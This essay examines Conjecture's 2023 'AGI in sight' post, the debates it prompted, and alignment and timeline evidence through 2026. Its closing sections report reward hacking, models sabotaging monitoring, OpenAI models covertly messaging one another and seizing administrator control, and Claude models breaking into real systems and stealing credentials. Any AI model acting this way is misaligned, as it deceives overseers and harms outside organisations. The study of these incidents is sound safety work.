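# Conjecture's "AGI in sight" (2023) and the case for slowing AI before alignment is solved

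## What the post says, and who wrote it

*AGI in sight* is a short essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most of what human minds can do. Andrea Miotti and Gabriel Alfour, both then at the London company Conjecture, posted it on 18 February 2023 on the company's website and on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two forums whose readers have long debated the risks of AI. They argued that AGI was close, that nobody had a working method for making it safe, and that several companies were racing to build it anyway.

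The essay's five-year forecast runs to February 2028, so as of December 2026 its deadline has not passed. Miotti, who co-wrote the essay, now campaigns politically on the same concern. ControlAI's *About Us* lists Miotti as founder and chief executive of the non-profit, which drafts bills and lobbies politicians in Britain and the United States. It wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. According to ControlAI's *Andrea Miotti*, over 100 UK lawmakers support the campaign. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, an opinion piece for TIME, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

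### Conjecture and the two authors

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Alfour founded Conjecture to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Outside accounts put the founding in late 2021, but *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work* (Conjecture, 2022) gives March 2022, with three founders and five early employees. The company raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from venture capitalists.

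Conjecture is a for-profit company, which is unusual for an organization doing safety research. Conjecture (2022), in *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, explained that selling products would let it raise money quickly and offer researchers years of security, while the founders kept complete control. In the same announcement, published in April 2022, the company wrote "We default to short timelines", where a timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. The founders therefore expected AGI early more than half a year before ChatGPT, and the February 2023 essay set out at length what the company had assumed from the start.

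Alfour had previously run Marigold, a software firm of more than 30 people that worked on the core of the Tezos cryptocurrency. Miotti joined Conjecture in June 2022 after working in technology-policy consulting in Brussels, according to The Org's *Andrea Miotti*. ITIF's *Andrea Miotti*, a speaker page from an American think tank, lists Miotti as Head of AI Policy and Governance in September 2022.

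Miotti and Alfour published the post at a time of excitement about chatbots. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and in February 2023 Microsoft added a similar chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Both are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Miotti and Alfour noted that while they were writing, Microsoft had put what might be OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4 on Bing, connected to the internet. Microsoft confirmed the next month that it was GPT-4.

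### AGI in under five years

"AGI in sight" gives AGI a "significant probability" of arriving in less than five years. Its conclusion uses stronger wording, "AGI by default very soon", which sounds like more than an even chance. The post doesn't give a percentage, so a reader who wants to score the forecast has to choose one.

Their evidence is a list of recent advances in AI capabilities, meaning what systems can do, as distinct from whether they are safe. Conjecture's list includes agents such as DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption images and move a robot arm. It also includes models that handle pictures and sound (Stable Diffusion for making images, Whisper for transcribing speech) and several robotics projects, three of which were added after a reader pointed out that the original example was weak. The last and broadest item is AIs that beat humans at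 almost any task with a defined benchmark, or standard test. Several readers called that claim plainly false.

The forecast rests on Miotti and Alfour's statement that they could think of no remaining obstacle that they expected to last more than six months "after efforts are invested to take it down". The six months apply to each obstacle separately and begin only when somebody starts work on it, so this is not a forecast of AGI in six months, though it is easy to misread it as one. Ten obstacles that took six months each would fill the whole five years if researchers had to clear them one after another. The statement also covers only the obstacles that Miotti and Alfour had in mind, and a forecaster's worst errors tend to come from obstacles they did not foresee.

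They invited technically informed readers to say in the comments whether any major obstacle was left, but asked them not to name it. They gave no reason, but readers assumed the concern was that a public list might help AGI developers, which would fit Conjecture's strict internal rules on sharing research. The request made the post's central claim very hard to test where they had published it.

The post also doesn't define AGI. It comes closest in the part about companies, where it says that general AIs already exist and "just are not powerful enough yet to count as True AGIs". On that view, existing systems fall short only in degree and no new discovery is needed, which helps explain the post's confidence. But it leaves open how much power would be enough, so two people could look at the same system in 2028 and disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

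### Five failings in safety

Conjecture's essay lists five failings that left the field unready to control AGI if it was near. One was that nobody knew how to make LLMs truthful, and they invented things constantly. Another was that optimizers, programs that search for whatever scores best on some measure, often broke their own setup, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the simulated world they were meant to learn in. This is usually called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Conjecture complained that very few people drew a general lesson from such cases.

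According to "AGI in sight", interpretability, research into how a model's internal computations produce its outputs, was in its infancy, so people were "completely in the dark about nearly all decisions taken by large models". Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, had "not worked well so far". Fine-tuning, further training on a chosen set of examples, had not worked well either, and models remained unhelpful, untruthful and inconsistent. No one could predict what a new model would be able to do. More than two years after GPT-3's release, users were still finding out what it could do.

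These complaints are not equally serious. A chatbot that makes up a fact is unreliable, but that does not mean a stronger one would be dangerous. Miotti and Alfour connected the two by predicting that, as models grew more powerful, harder optimization would push them towards stranger extremes and so towards worse misbehaviour. They gave little support for this, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped to develop RLHF, thought their evidence was poorly chosen.

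In a disclaimer at the end, they say that the essay does not go deeply into their reasons, and they list four points on which they expected readers to disagree. The first is that adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, show what to expect from any system under enough optimization pressure. The second is that an advanced system is hard to monitor, because much of its thinking will happen outside it as it interacts with the world. The third is that even perfect interpretability would miss this outside thinking. The fourth is that more data will not fix RLHF, because the method does nothing about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training in order to pursue other aims later. People who rate such a model's answers would see only the good behaviour. These four points come closest in the essay to an argument that alignment is hard in principle,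 rather than just unfinished in 2023.

### The race

In this debate, a race means that developers speed up or skip precautions because others might reach AGI first. Miotti and Alfour called it the "worst game of chicken ever" and declined to discuss the companies' motives, since they saw the effect as the same regardless. As examples, the post quotes three companies' statements of purpose. Adept, a start-up, wanted its model to operate "every software tool and API in the world" and called this the safest path to general intelligence. DeepMind's mission was to "solve intelligence". OpenAI's was to build "safe and beneficial AGI", or to help others do so. Miotti and Alfour granted that OpenAI's statement put more emphasis on safety, but they considered the company a major instigator of the race because of GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

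The quotations show that all three companies meant to build general AI. They do not show that any of them was cutting corners for fear of a rival, which a race in the harmful sense also requires. The better evidence for such a race is the eight arguments against slowing down that the authors had heard repeatedly in conversation. Two rest on the idea that it is better for one's own side to have AGI first than for a rival to. People who reason like that are racing by their own account, though the essay does not identify any of them.

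Miotti and Alfour also knew of no regulation to slow AGI development, and no major AI company that had helped slow it or publicly shown interest in doing so.

### What the authors recommended

"AGI in sight" does not call for a moratorium, and its longest recommendation is to question people who work on AI. It suggests asking them whether the world should race towards AGI and, if so, why, or if not, whether it should slow down. Readers should also ask what each person's organisation is doing to advance capabilities compared with what it is doing to hold them back, and what alignment plans the person and the organisation have. Anyone who doesn't know whether a plan exists should be asked if they have raised the question with their manager or chief executive. The essay then encourages readers to share the answers through private networks or on Twitter. Conjecture calls this gossip "prosocial"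 because, it argues, silence helps people who lie in private conversation and tell each listener what they want to hear.

The other recommendation is to work on technical problems narrower than full alignment, where researchers can quickly tell whether they are making progress. Miotti and Alfour were "not hopeful that full alignment can be solved anytime soon". Their one example of a narrower problem is boundedness, which means keeping what a system can do within known limits. Conjecture set out the idea a week later, on 25 February, in a proposal called Cognitive Emulation. The company's summary, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, gives the goal as "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs", and describes this as a far simpler step on the way to a full solution. Roughly, Conjecture hoped to build systems that reason in human-like steps, so that people could follow their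 reasoning and know their limits. Conjecture released few details, and outsiders found the plan hard to judge.

The text of "AGI in sight" supports reading it as a case for putting a slowdown before research. A slowdown here means any deliberate delay of capabilities, whether by one company, by agreement or by law. The authors plainly deplored the lack of one. They treated the case for racing as something its supporters had an interest in believing, told readers to ask organisations what they were doing to slow down, and closed with the image of a car without an airbag whose occupants are "accelerating towards the wall".

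Other passages count against that reading. When the authors discuss what can be done, they write about research. They discuss boundedness, invite readers to work with them, and recommend reading four alignment thinkers (Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and John Wentworth). They propose no law, treaty or limit on model size. They never explicitly rank the two.

A reader can infer the ranking, but only with one more premise. If AGI may come within five years and full alignment will not, then either someone must buy time or something less than full alignment must be good enough. Boundedness is a bet that something less might be enough. A reader who doubts this is left with delay. I think most of the essay's tone favors delay, even though its only concrete technical proposal does not.

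### The discussions of 2022

The advice to question people followed a change in Conjecture's own views. Its founders began with little faith in coordination between AI organisations. By November 2022 the company reported that other alignment groups had turned out more eager to cooperate than expected, and that public debate might shift what researchers worked on. It admitted in the same document that its coordination efforts had not slowed capabilities relative to safety. At the end of that year it started a series of written debates, modelled on conversations that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment organisation, had held in 2021.

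Miotti's *Retrospective on the 2022 Conjecture AI Discussions* describes how the discussions worked. Conjecture invited people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, MIRI, Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), and the funders Open Philanthropy and FTX Future Fund, as well as some independent researchers. It gave priority to the companies building AGI. Participants talked in pairs, typing for about two hours in a private Slack channel, with a moderator where possible. The default topic was "How hard is Alignment?". Afterwards, participants could clarify their positions, remove sensitive passages or veto publication.

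Miotti (2023) called this the "minimum-viable coordination step" in *2022 Conjecture AI Discussions*. On this view, organisations cannot coordinate without common knowledge of one another's positions, meaning that each knows what the others believe and knows that the others know it too. For example, a company that would slow down if its rivals did has little to offer them until it learns whether they consider the danger real.

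Most of the people Conjecture approached were keen to take part, but many checked with their employers and then said the organisation would not approve. People from ARC, DeepMind and OpenAI took part, as did one independent researcher. After the OpenAI researcher's discussion, OpenAI "strongly recommended" that its employee not publish it, and Conjecture held it back. Miotti's collection contains two debates, one between Christiano and Alfour and one between Leahy and Rohin Shah of DeepMind.

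Miotti considered the organisations' reluctance harmful. The reluctance is weaker evidence about their views on AI risk, since a cautious legal department would produce the same refusals, and Miotti does not report OpenAI's reasons. Conjecture said it failed to get more people to agree partly because it lacked standing in the field. Still, the episode explains the essay's enthusiasm for gossip, which might otherwise look odd. Readers were meant to learn, through individual conversations, the positions that employers had kept their staff from publishing.

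### An interested party

Miotti and Alfour warned in Conjecture's essay, "We work at Conjecture, so what we write should be read as biased". The bias is probably toward alarm, since a company that raises money to work on alignment gains when people believe the problem is urgent and unsolved. But Conjecture had also been hard on its own work, conceding in November 2022 that most of it had made no meaningful progress on alignment. More troubling, Miotti and Alfour said things were "worse than what is described in the post" but withheld the details to protect private conversations and to avoid social and legal penalties. Readers cannot check that claim and should probably give it little weight.

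In June 2023 two anonymous critics accused Conjecture's leaders of having fed the AI race themselves. Leahy had earlier helped to found EleutherAI, a research collective that released large language models publicly, and the critics held that EleutherAI had been pivotal in the creation of Stability AI, a company that presents itself as an AGI developer. They added that Conjecture's investors would push it towards capabilities, though they judged its contribution to the race far smaller than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Conjecture's leaders called the critique a hit piece and declined to answer it point by point. Their published reply blamed the race on OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which they said were building superintelligence because they wanted to and not because investors demanded it. The critics answered that other companies' conduct did not remove their concerns about Conjecture, and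 the reply does contain little about EleutherAI's role. It is much more explicit than the February essay about slowing down. Conjecture's leaders wrote that without a solution to alignment, any organisation should stop development, and that people who cared about the race should push for a ban on superintelligence.

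## How near was AGI?

The best argument for Miotti and Alfour's forecast is the progress of the five years before it. They recalled that in 2018 many obstacles seemed to lie between existing AI and AGI. Most of the advances they listed since then came from training large neural networks with more data and computing power. If one method can overcome many obstacles, then obstacles that look separate may not be, and the same method may overcome the rest. Money was also coming into AI. One LessWrong reader pointed out that ChatGPT had proved AI's commercial value just as the cryptocurrency crash freed investors to look for something new.

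This is a reasonable argument for a real chance of AGI by 2028. Miotti and Alfour claimed much more, and readers mostly attacked the extra claims.

### The six-month claim

The most detailed objection came from a LessWrong commenter who gave AGI an even chance of arriving within eight to nine years. The commenter agreed that AGI might come within five years, but called the claim that no known obstacle would last six months "absurdly far off the mark". DeepMind's AlphaGo took at least a year and a half to reach a professional level at Go. OpenAI Five took at least two and a half years to do the same in the video game Dota 2, and only in a restricted version. DeepMind worked for at least three years on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, before publishing its best-known version. All three projects had large, well-funded teams throughout.

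The commenter anticipated and accepted two replies: that researchers now had more computing power and better methods, and that neither company had put its whole staff on these problems. Both replies are fair, but Go, Dota and protein folding are narrow problems that suit AI unusually well, so a typical obstacle to AGI should take longer. Miotti and Alfour could also have answered that each project contained several obstacles, none of which lasted six months. That would save the claim but remove most of its content, since anyone can divide a three-year problem into six-month pieces after it has been solved.

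Self-driving cars are harder for Conjecture to explain. Engineers had worked on them publicly since at least 2005, and companies had spent billions of dollars. One commenter defended the field's record by saying that a car must be almost perfect, while people put up with a chatbot that is right about 80% of the time. This explains the delay, but it also means reliability was an obstacle that had already lasted far longer than six months.

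Other readers objected that few specialists would agree with the post. One offered to bet that ten authors from the main machine-learning conferences could together name more than ten well-defined obstacles to AGI. Another doubted that even a third of the researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would sign the six-month statement. The reply was that specialists had a poor record. ChatGPT had caught Google unprepared, and one commenter had just met language researchers who were "utterly blindsided" when problems they thought unsolvable in the near future were solved almost overnight. This record is a good reason to distrust a specialist who says a problem will take decades, but a weaker reason to believe that it will take six months, because forecasters had also expected some advances too soon, such as self-driving cars.

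Much of this dispute was not about how near AGI was. The commenter who wrote the strongest attack on the post more or less accepted its headline forecast. The commenter's median was eight to nine years. If AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived, that median implies about a one-in-three chance within five years, which most people would call significant.

Either claim could be true while the other is false. If companies work at the same time on several obstacles that each take two years to overcome, AGI could arrive in little more than two years even though the six-month claim is false. AGI could also be far off even if the six-month claim is true, if enough obstacles have to be overcome one after another.

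### Benchmarks and robots

Readers objected more to the claim that AI was superhuman at nearly any task with a benchmark. One called it "just a false claim", even for tasks done entirely on a computer. Another thought it "painfully overstated" and likely to put off the undecided people the authors wanted to persuade. The best objection was that researchers tend to build benchmarks for problems they think AI has a chance of solving, so a long list of beaten benchmarks is little evidence of how AI would do at the many jobs people are still paid to do. Nobody in the thread gave evidence for the claim as written, and it was wrong in 2023.

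A commenter offered robotics as a counterexample to the claim that AGI was near, asking for a single robot that could play football about as well as a nine-year-old, dance a tango in a crowded room and clean a building it had never entered. Defenders of short timelines replied that such tasks are a poor test, because engineers automate housework by building a dishwasher, which is much easier than building a robot to stand at the sink. They also argued that robotics lacked data and money but no longer lacked a method. Three days into the exchange, Google published PaLM-E, a language model that could direct robots, and the commenter quoted its developers' remark that robot data was much scarcer than text or images.

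The dishwasher answer works for a factory or a kitchen, where people can rearrange the surroundings to suit the machine. It works less well as a defence of *general* intelligence, because a large part of being general is coping with places that nobody has prepared.

### What would count as AGI?

Several readers complained that the post left "AGI" undefined. One asked whether it meant a more competent ChatGPT, a system with long-term memory that never stopped thinking, or an agent with clear goals of its own. A defender replied that Miotti and Alfour were using the forum's usual definition, "a machine capable of behaving intelligently over many domains". A critic answered that ChatGPT arguably met this definition already, which would mean the forecast had come true before the post appeared. One commenter reserved the term for a system that could eventually develop far-future technology with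 almost no human help, a much higher standard by which the forecast could easily fail.

"Significant probability" is also hard to grade because it could mean very different numbers. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. If "significant" meant 20% and AGI has not arrived by the deadline, the forecast scores 0.04, which is very good. If it meant 60%, which fits the post's conclusion better, the same outcome scores 0.36, worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. One reader suggested that the phrase meant only a probability worth drawing to people's attention, in which case hardly any outcome would count against the forecast.

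### Secrecy and the missing model

Commenters disagreed over the request to report obstacles without naming them. One defended it by writing, "If you're wrong, why talk? If you're right, you're accelerating the end". Others added that developers often fail to recognise a problem they keep running into, so describing it clearly can be a large part of solving it, and that a shared list would let each researcher work on more obstacles at once.

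Critics thought the request to keep quiet about obstacles to AGI was unhealthy in a post that told people not to trust blindly. One was tempted to write a reply setting out the obstacles but held off for the time being, partly because others had implied that publishing it might be dangerous. This was a real drawback of the request, since an unpublished rebuttal can't correct anyone. Critics also doubted that silence would achieve much, because companies building AGI would meet the obstacles anyway. One episode in the thread supports this doubt. A commenter who had worked in AI on and off since 1979 kept quiet about the "agency overhang", roughly the gap between what language models knew and how well they could act on it, until Jeffrey Ladish published a post on the same subject.

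The case for silence is strongest for specific technical ideas, which several people in the thread suggested sharing privately. The case is weak when silence shields a forecast from criticism. One reader sensibly proposed saying how many years the obstacles would add without naming them, and estimated about three. Such estimates would have let people test the forecast without helping anyone build AGI.

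A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected more broadly that there were good arguments for a median of five to ten years, but that the post did not make them and instead "tells people to panic and gossip". The critic wanted a model whose parts readers could examine, and linked to one based on what researchers could do with a trillion times more computing power. The disclaimer at the end of the post is a fair excuse for its brevity. But the post gave readers who began with a different view of AGI no argument to work through, so they could only decide how far to trust its authors.

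### The forecast in December 2026

One LessWrong commenter described two developments that would be more worrying than the progress of early 2023. The first was a feedback loop in which AI helped to improve AI. The second was a scientific breakthrough due to AI that required more than checking a vast number of cases, such as a theory of quantum gravity, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or a solution to an open problem in computational complexity theory. The commenter thought such breakthroughs "unlikely at this point" and added that AI was also lagging in the physical world.

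Two of those three breakthroughs came within seven weeks of each other in autumn 2026. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions of complexity theory. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and decades of work had produced only slight improvements, so theorists assumed that nobody could lower the exponent. The new method takes about *n*^1.9992 steps. The other assumption concerns finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, where the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995. The savings are tiny (for a million numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent saves about 1%), but theorists had relied on both assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard.

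Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm. It adapts a 1982 matrix multiplication method to skip work on entries the problem does not need. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had tried similar approaches without success, then simplified and extended Claude's algorithm.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that Levent Alpöge had proved it working with Claude. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

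The commenter had imagined training a model on a pile of papers and having it simply produce a proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge's proof took months of expert guidance. But the commenter was not far off, because in October OpenAI had released more than 370 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt. These results are strong evidence against the view, held by some in 2023, that language models could not do original reasoning. They are weaker evidence about work outside mathematics, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

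There is now also evidence of a feedback loop. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, with access to data on unreleased models and interviews with about fifteen employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, and tentatively put AI's share of the current acceleration at about 80%. The uncertainty is large. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included.

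METR also found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, a point Mowshowitz (2026) emphasised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Miotti and Alfour had made a similar claim about obstacles to AGI in 2023. Again the public cannot check, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Unlike Miotti and Alfour, though, METR had seen the data. According to Mowshowitz, its staff had not expected to find much acceleration, which is another example for the argument that specialists keep being surprised.

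In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what a doubling would imply. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI progress comes from both better methods and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Better methods take both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast (2² to 3²). Cotra raises this to roughly ten because the easy discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

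If the acceleration is self-reinforcing, Cotra's simplest extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That result depends heavily on one company's internal index and on the assumption that no new obstacles appear. Still, this is the kind of model the critic on the Effective Altruism Forum had asked for. A reader who thinks experiments matter twice as much as labour can replace the square with a cube, which raises the required speed-up to between 8 and 27 times, and judge whether that is believable.

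According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", though it based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done.

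However, AI agents had not taken over the research. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, so even under this fast forecast, people would still be in charge at the end of 2026. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and it is uncertain how well agents do on messier work, where somebody must first decide what is worth doing. Better tests may not settle this soon, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Proofs and faster AI research are not evidence that a robot can clean an unfamiliar building. Anyone whose definition of AGI includes physical work should be much less confident that it will arrive by February 2028.

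The six-month claim has fared worse than the five-year forecast. By December 2026, more than 45 months had passed since the post, enough time to overcome seven six-month obstacles in a row, and companies had spent enormous sums trying to do so. Leading developers still spoke of AGI as a future development. Either some obstacle lasted longer than six months, more than seven had to be overcome in sequence, or new ones appeared that Miotti and Alfour did not have in mind. In the second and third cases, their claim would still be literally true, but it was a poor guide to when AGI would arrive.

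Miotti and Alfour's five-year forecast may yet come true, and estimates from two founders of DeepMind fall on either side of its deadline. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, or late 2028 at the earliest. In November, according to Digg, Shane Legg gave "Minimal AGI" a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both have an interest in the technology seeming close, and they define AGI differently. Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing whether a system that knew only the science of 1911 could work out general relativity. Legg's term suggests a lower bar. If Minimal AGI arrives before 2028, the forecast will have been right by Legg's definition but could still be wrong by Hassabis's.

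## Could alignment research succeed in time?

If AGI arrives by 2028, much depends on how far alignment research has progressed by then. Miotti and Alfour thought it was going badly. Christiano, one of the four thinkers whose work they recommended, replied in the comments that the problem was real but their evidence did not show it.

"AGI in sight" cited three links to support its claim that RLHF and fine-tuning had not worked well. The first led to a finding that RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, but Paul Christiano had never seen anyone explain why that was bad. The second led to evidence that Anthropic's models had different personalities after RLHF, which Christiano thought took some big leaps to connect with any harm. The third led to a list of problems that mostly repeated the first two before turning to theory.

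Christiano blamed most of the unhelpful, untruthful and inconsistent answers on limited capability. A weak model often cannot predict which answers people will rate highly, but models should get better at this as they become more capable. Alignment researchers worry about a different kind of failure, in which the model could do what people want but does something else.

Christiano still considered RLHF "obviously inadequate for aligning really powerful models", for two reasons. One is deceptive alignment, which raters cannot correct because they see only the good behaviour. The other is that people will eventually be unable to work out the consequences of a model's proposed actions. If a model drafts a plan for running a national power grid and the raters cannot tell a safe plan from a dangerous one, they will reward whichever looks better. Miotti and Alfour give deception only a line in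 their disclaimer and do not discuss the limits of the raters' judgement.

### The debate of December 2022

Christiano and Alfour had already argued about alignment on 11 December 2022, in one of the discussions Conjecture organised. The transcript, *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, contains much of the technical reasoning the post leaves out.

Alfour's pessimism started from the view that concepts such as intelligence and alignment are too big to study directly, and that people are bad at breaking them into smaller parts without a lot of numerical feedback. Alfour compared the problem to those in psychology, sociology and philosophy. Researchers would therefore struggle to predict when a system would begin to represent information in a new way. Alfour expected such changes when a system left the laboratory and could take notes, use tools and browse the internet.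 A model might store information in one place during training, then switch to a better place once it was in use, without anybody noticing. An interpretability tool that examined only the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would miss the change.

Christiano thought the feedback was much better than that. Researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking safely in weaker models, and could measure whether a remedy worked in a way that should carry over to an attempted AI takeover. Christiano thought there was an over 50% chance that they could study deceptive alignment in the same way, if it turned out to be a problem. Researchers can also test many safety methods early. For example, if a method depends on understanding a model's internals, they can check whether they understand those of a harmless model.

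Christiano also asked why a change in how models represent information should arrive at the same time as catastrophe. Alfour answered that the two need not coincide, as long as the change came too late for anyone to study it properly.

### A planner and its supervisor

For raters who cannot judge a plan, Christiano's remedy was an AI assistant. In its simplest form the scheme has four steps:

1. A planning AI proposes actions, and people evaluate a random sample of them.
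2. The evaluators question a supervisor AI about what each plan would do. If they ask what turning on a machine will do to the temperature of a room, it might give a 30% chance of a fall and a 70% chance of no change.
3. The planner's reward depends on how good the evaluators judge the consequences of its plan to be. The supervisor's reward depends on how accurate they judge its answers to be.
4. If every action that the planner knows people would reject on reflection reliably earns a low reward, training favours a planner that tries to produce good actions.

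The planner and the supervisor share one neural network and learn from the same data. If the planner uses a calculator, the supervisor also receives the result.

Alfour imagined a supervisor that can judge plans only a day ahead, and a planner that has learned to avoid plans that go wrong within that day. The planner then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes something that ends in disaster much later. The supervisor finds no fault with it, and people approve it. Christiano objected that the story skips the important step of how the planner gained this ability. If it tried ten techniques from the internet until one worked, he argued, a supervisor on the same network would have learned from the same ten attempts. Alfour suggested several ways a planner might improve, but none that would clearly improve it more than the supervisor.

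Christiano's reply is good, but it shows only that the supervisor could know as much as the planner. The supervisor's answers might still omit some of that knowledge, and Christiano's own research focused on this problem. The scheme also does little about deceptive alignment, since a planner could earn high rewards from an excellent supervisor and change its behaviour later.

### The larger system

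Alfour then raised another worry, which would apply even if the scheme worked. A model in use would accumulate notes, tools and other programs. This larger system would gradually do more of the thinking, and the model's beliefs would matter less. The system could become dangerous even though the model inside it was aligned and had not detected the danger. Two points in the post's disclaimer, on monitoring and interpretability, are short versions of this worry.

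Christiano called the argument "buck-passing". Here people are step 0, the AI they build is step 1, and whatever that AI builds or becomes part of is step 2. In Alfour's argument, step 1 is hard to align because it will fail to align step 2. If step 2 is hard only because it will build step 3, the argument just postpones the difficulty. Christiano compared the worry to people before the invention of writing asking how writing might change human values. Their descendants would have a long time to deal with that, he argued, and the best way to help them was to leave them in a good position.

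Alfour answered that AI systems would change much faster than human cultures. Christiano replied that AI would speed up both the problem and the solution, so Alfour had to show that the problem would speed up more. Alfour agreed, but they had little time left. Alfour's most concrete reason was that AI systems would have to do their alignment work before they became dangerous, and Alfour did not know how anyone could arrange that.

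They agreed that the crux was whether models that are individually aligned, in Christiano's narrow sense, would become parts of a larger, smarter system that is not aligned. Christiano accepted that RLHF, interpretability and training on adversarial examples would not help with that. He also accepted that a model with only "pencil and paper" could in principle produce kinds of thinking that do not happen inside the model. Such a system might take power from everyone even though no part of the network represented the plan. They disagreed about whether people had to solve this problem themselves or could leave it to the AI systems they had aligned.

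Rohin Shah and Connor Leahy had a similar dispute the same month. Leahy expected AI to become more capable in sudden jumps, as humans did once they had language and science, and aims that had looked right to go wrong afterwards. For example, evolution gave people a desire for sex, which usually led to children until people invented contraception. Shah agreed that aims could go wrong like this, but thought change would be slow enough for teams with good tools to supervise models until the models were about as coherent as a person. By then, he thought, a model's aims might be good enough for it to keep itself aligned. Leahy objected that Shah was leaving the hard part to tools nobody had built. Leahy put the chance of AI escaping control and causing extinction or something similar at 90%, and Shah put it below 50%.

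Shah also suggested judging progress by whether developers can fix cases in which a model does something bad even though it had the knowledge to do something good.

### Reward hacking in and out of the laboratory

By Shah's standard, reward hacking has gone badly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a 2025 METR experiment in which a model cheated 80% of the time. Adding "Please do not cheat" did not change the rate. When asked to use only methods that the task's designer would have intended, the model cheated 95% of the time. The increase may be chance, but the request did not help. Rogero, who writes for MIRI, finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but studies disagree about whether they cheat more often. Miotti and Alfour predicted worse misbehaviour from stronger models, and they were right about its severity.

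In November 2025 Anthropic published the kind of study Christiano had in mind. According to Rogero, models that learned to cheat in training also became far more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. RLHF removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested only the chats would have thought the problem solved, which is close to what Alfour feared. But the researchers found the remaining misbehaviour in the laboratory, as Christiano said they could.

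Eight months later, similar behaviour reached the internet. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models had spent more than two months exploiting an internal software management system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI learned of it only when the system crashed in early July 2026. The company patched the flaws and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

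Claude models caused incidents too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a UK government test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had enabled internet access and disabled the usual cyber safeguards, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases, in which Claude broke into real systems after an evaluator wrongly told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. That suggests such attacks were rare, although an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four.

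*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cheating in training could cause such attacks. The researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulations of the recent incidents, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and other credentials, and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. The model never made an unauthorised attack before this training. However, the cheating model looked aligned when a test had no obvious grader, and the researchers warned that ordinary behavioural tests would hardly have revealed the problem. They found no sign of self-preservation or of aims beyond the task, so this was not deceptive alignment in the full sense.

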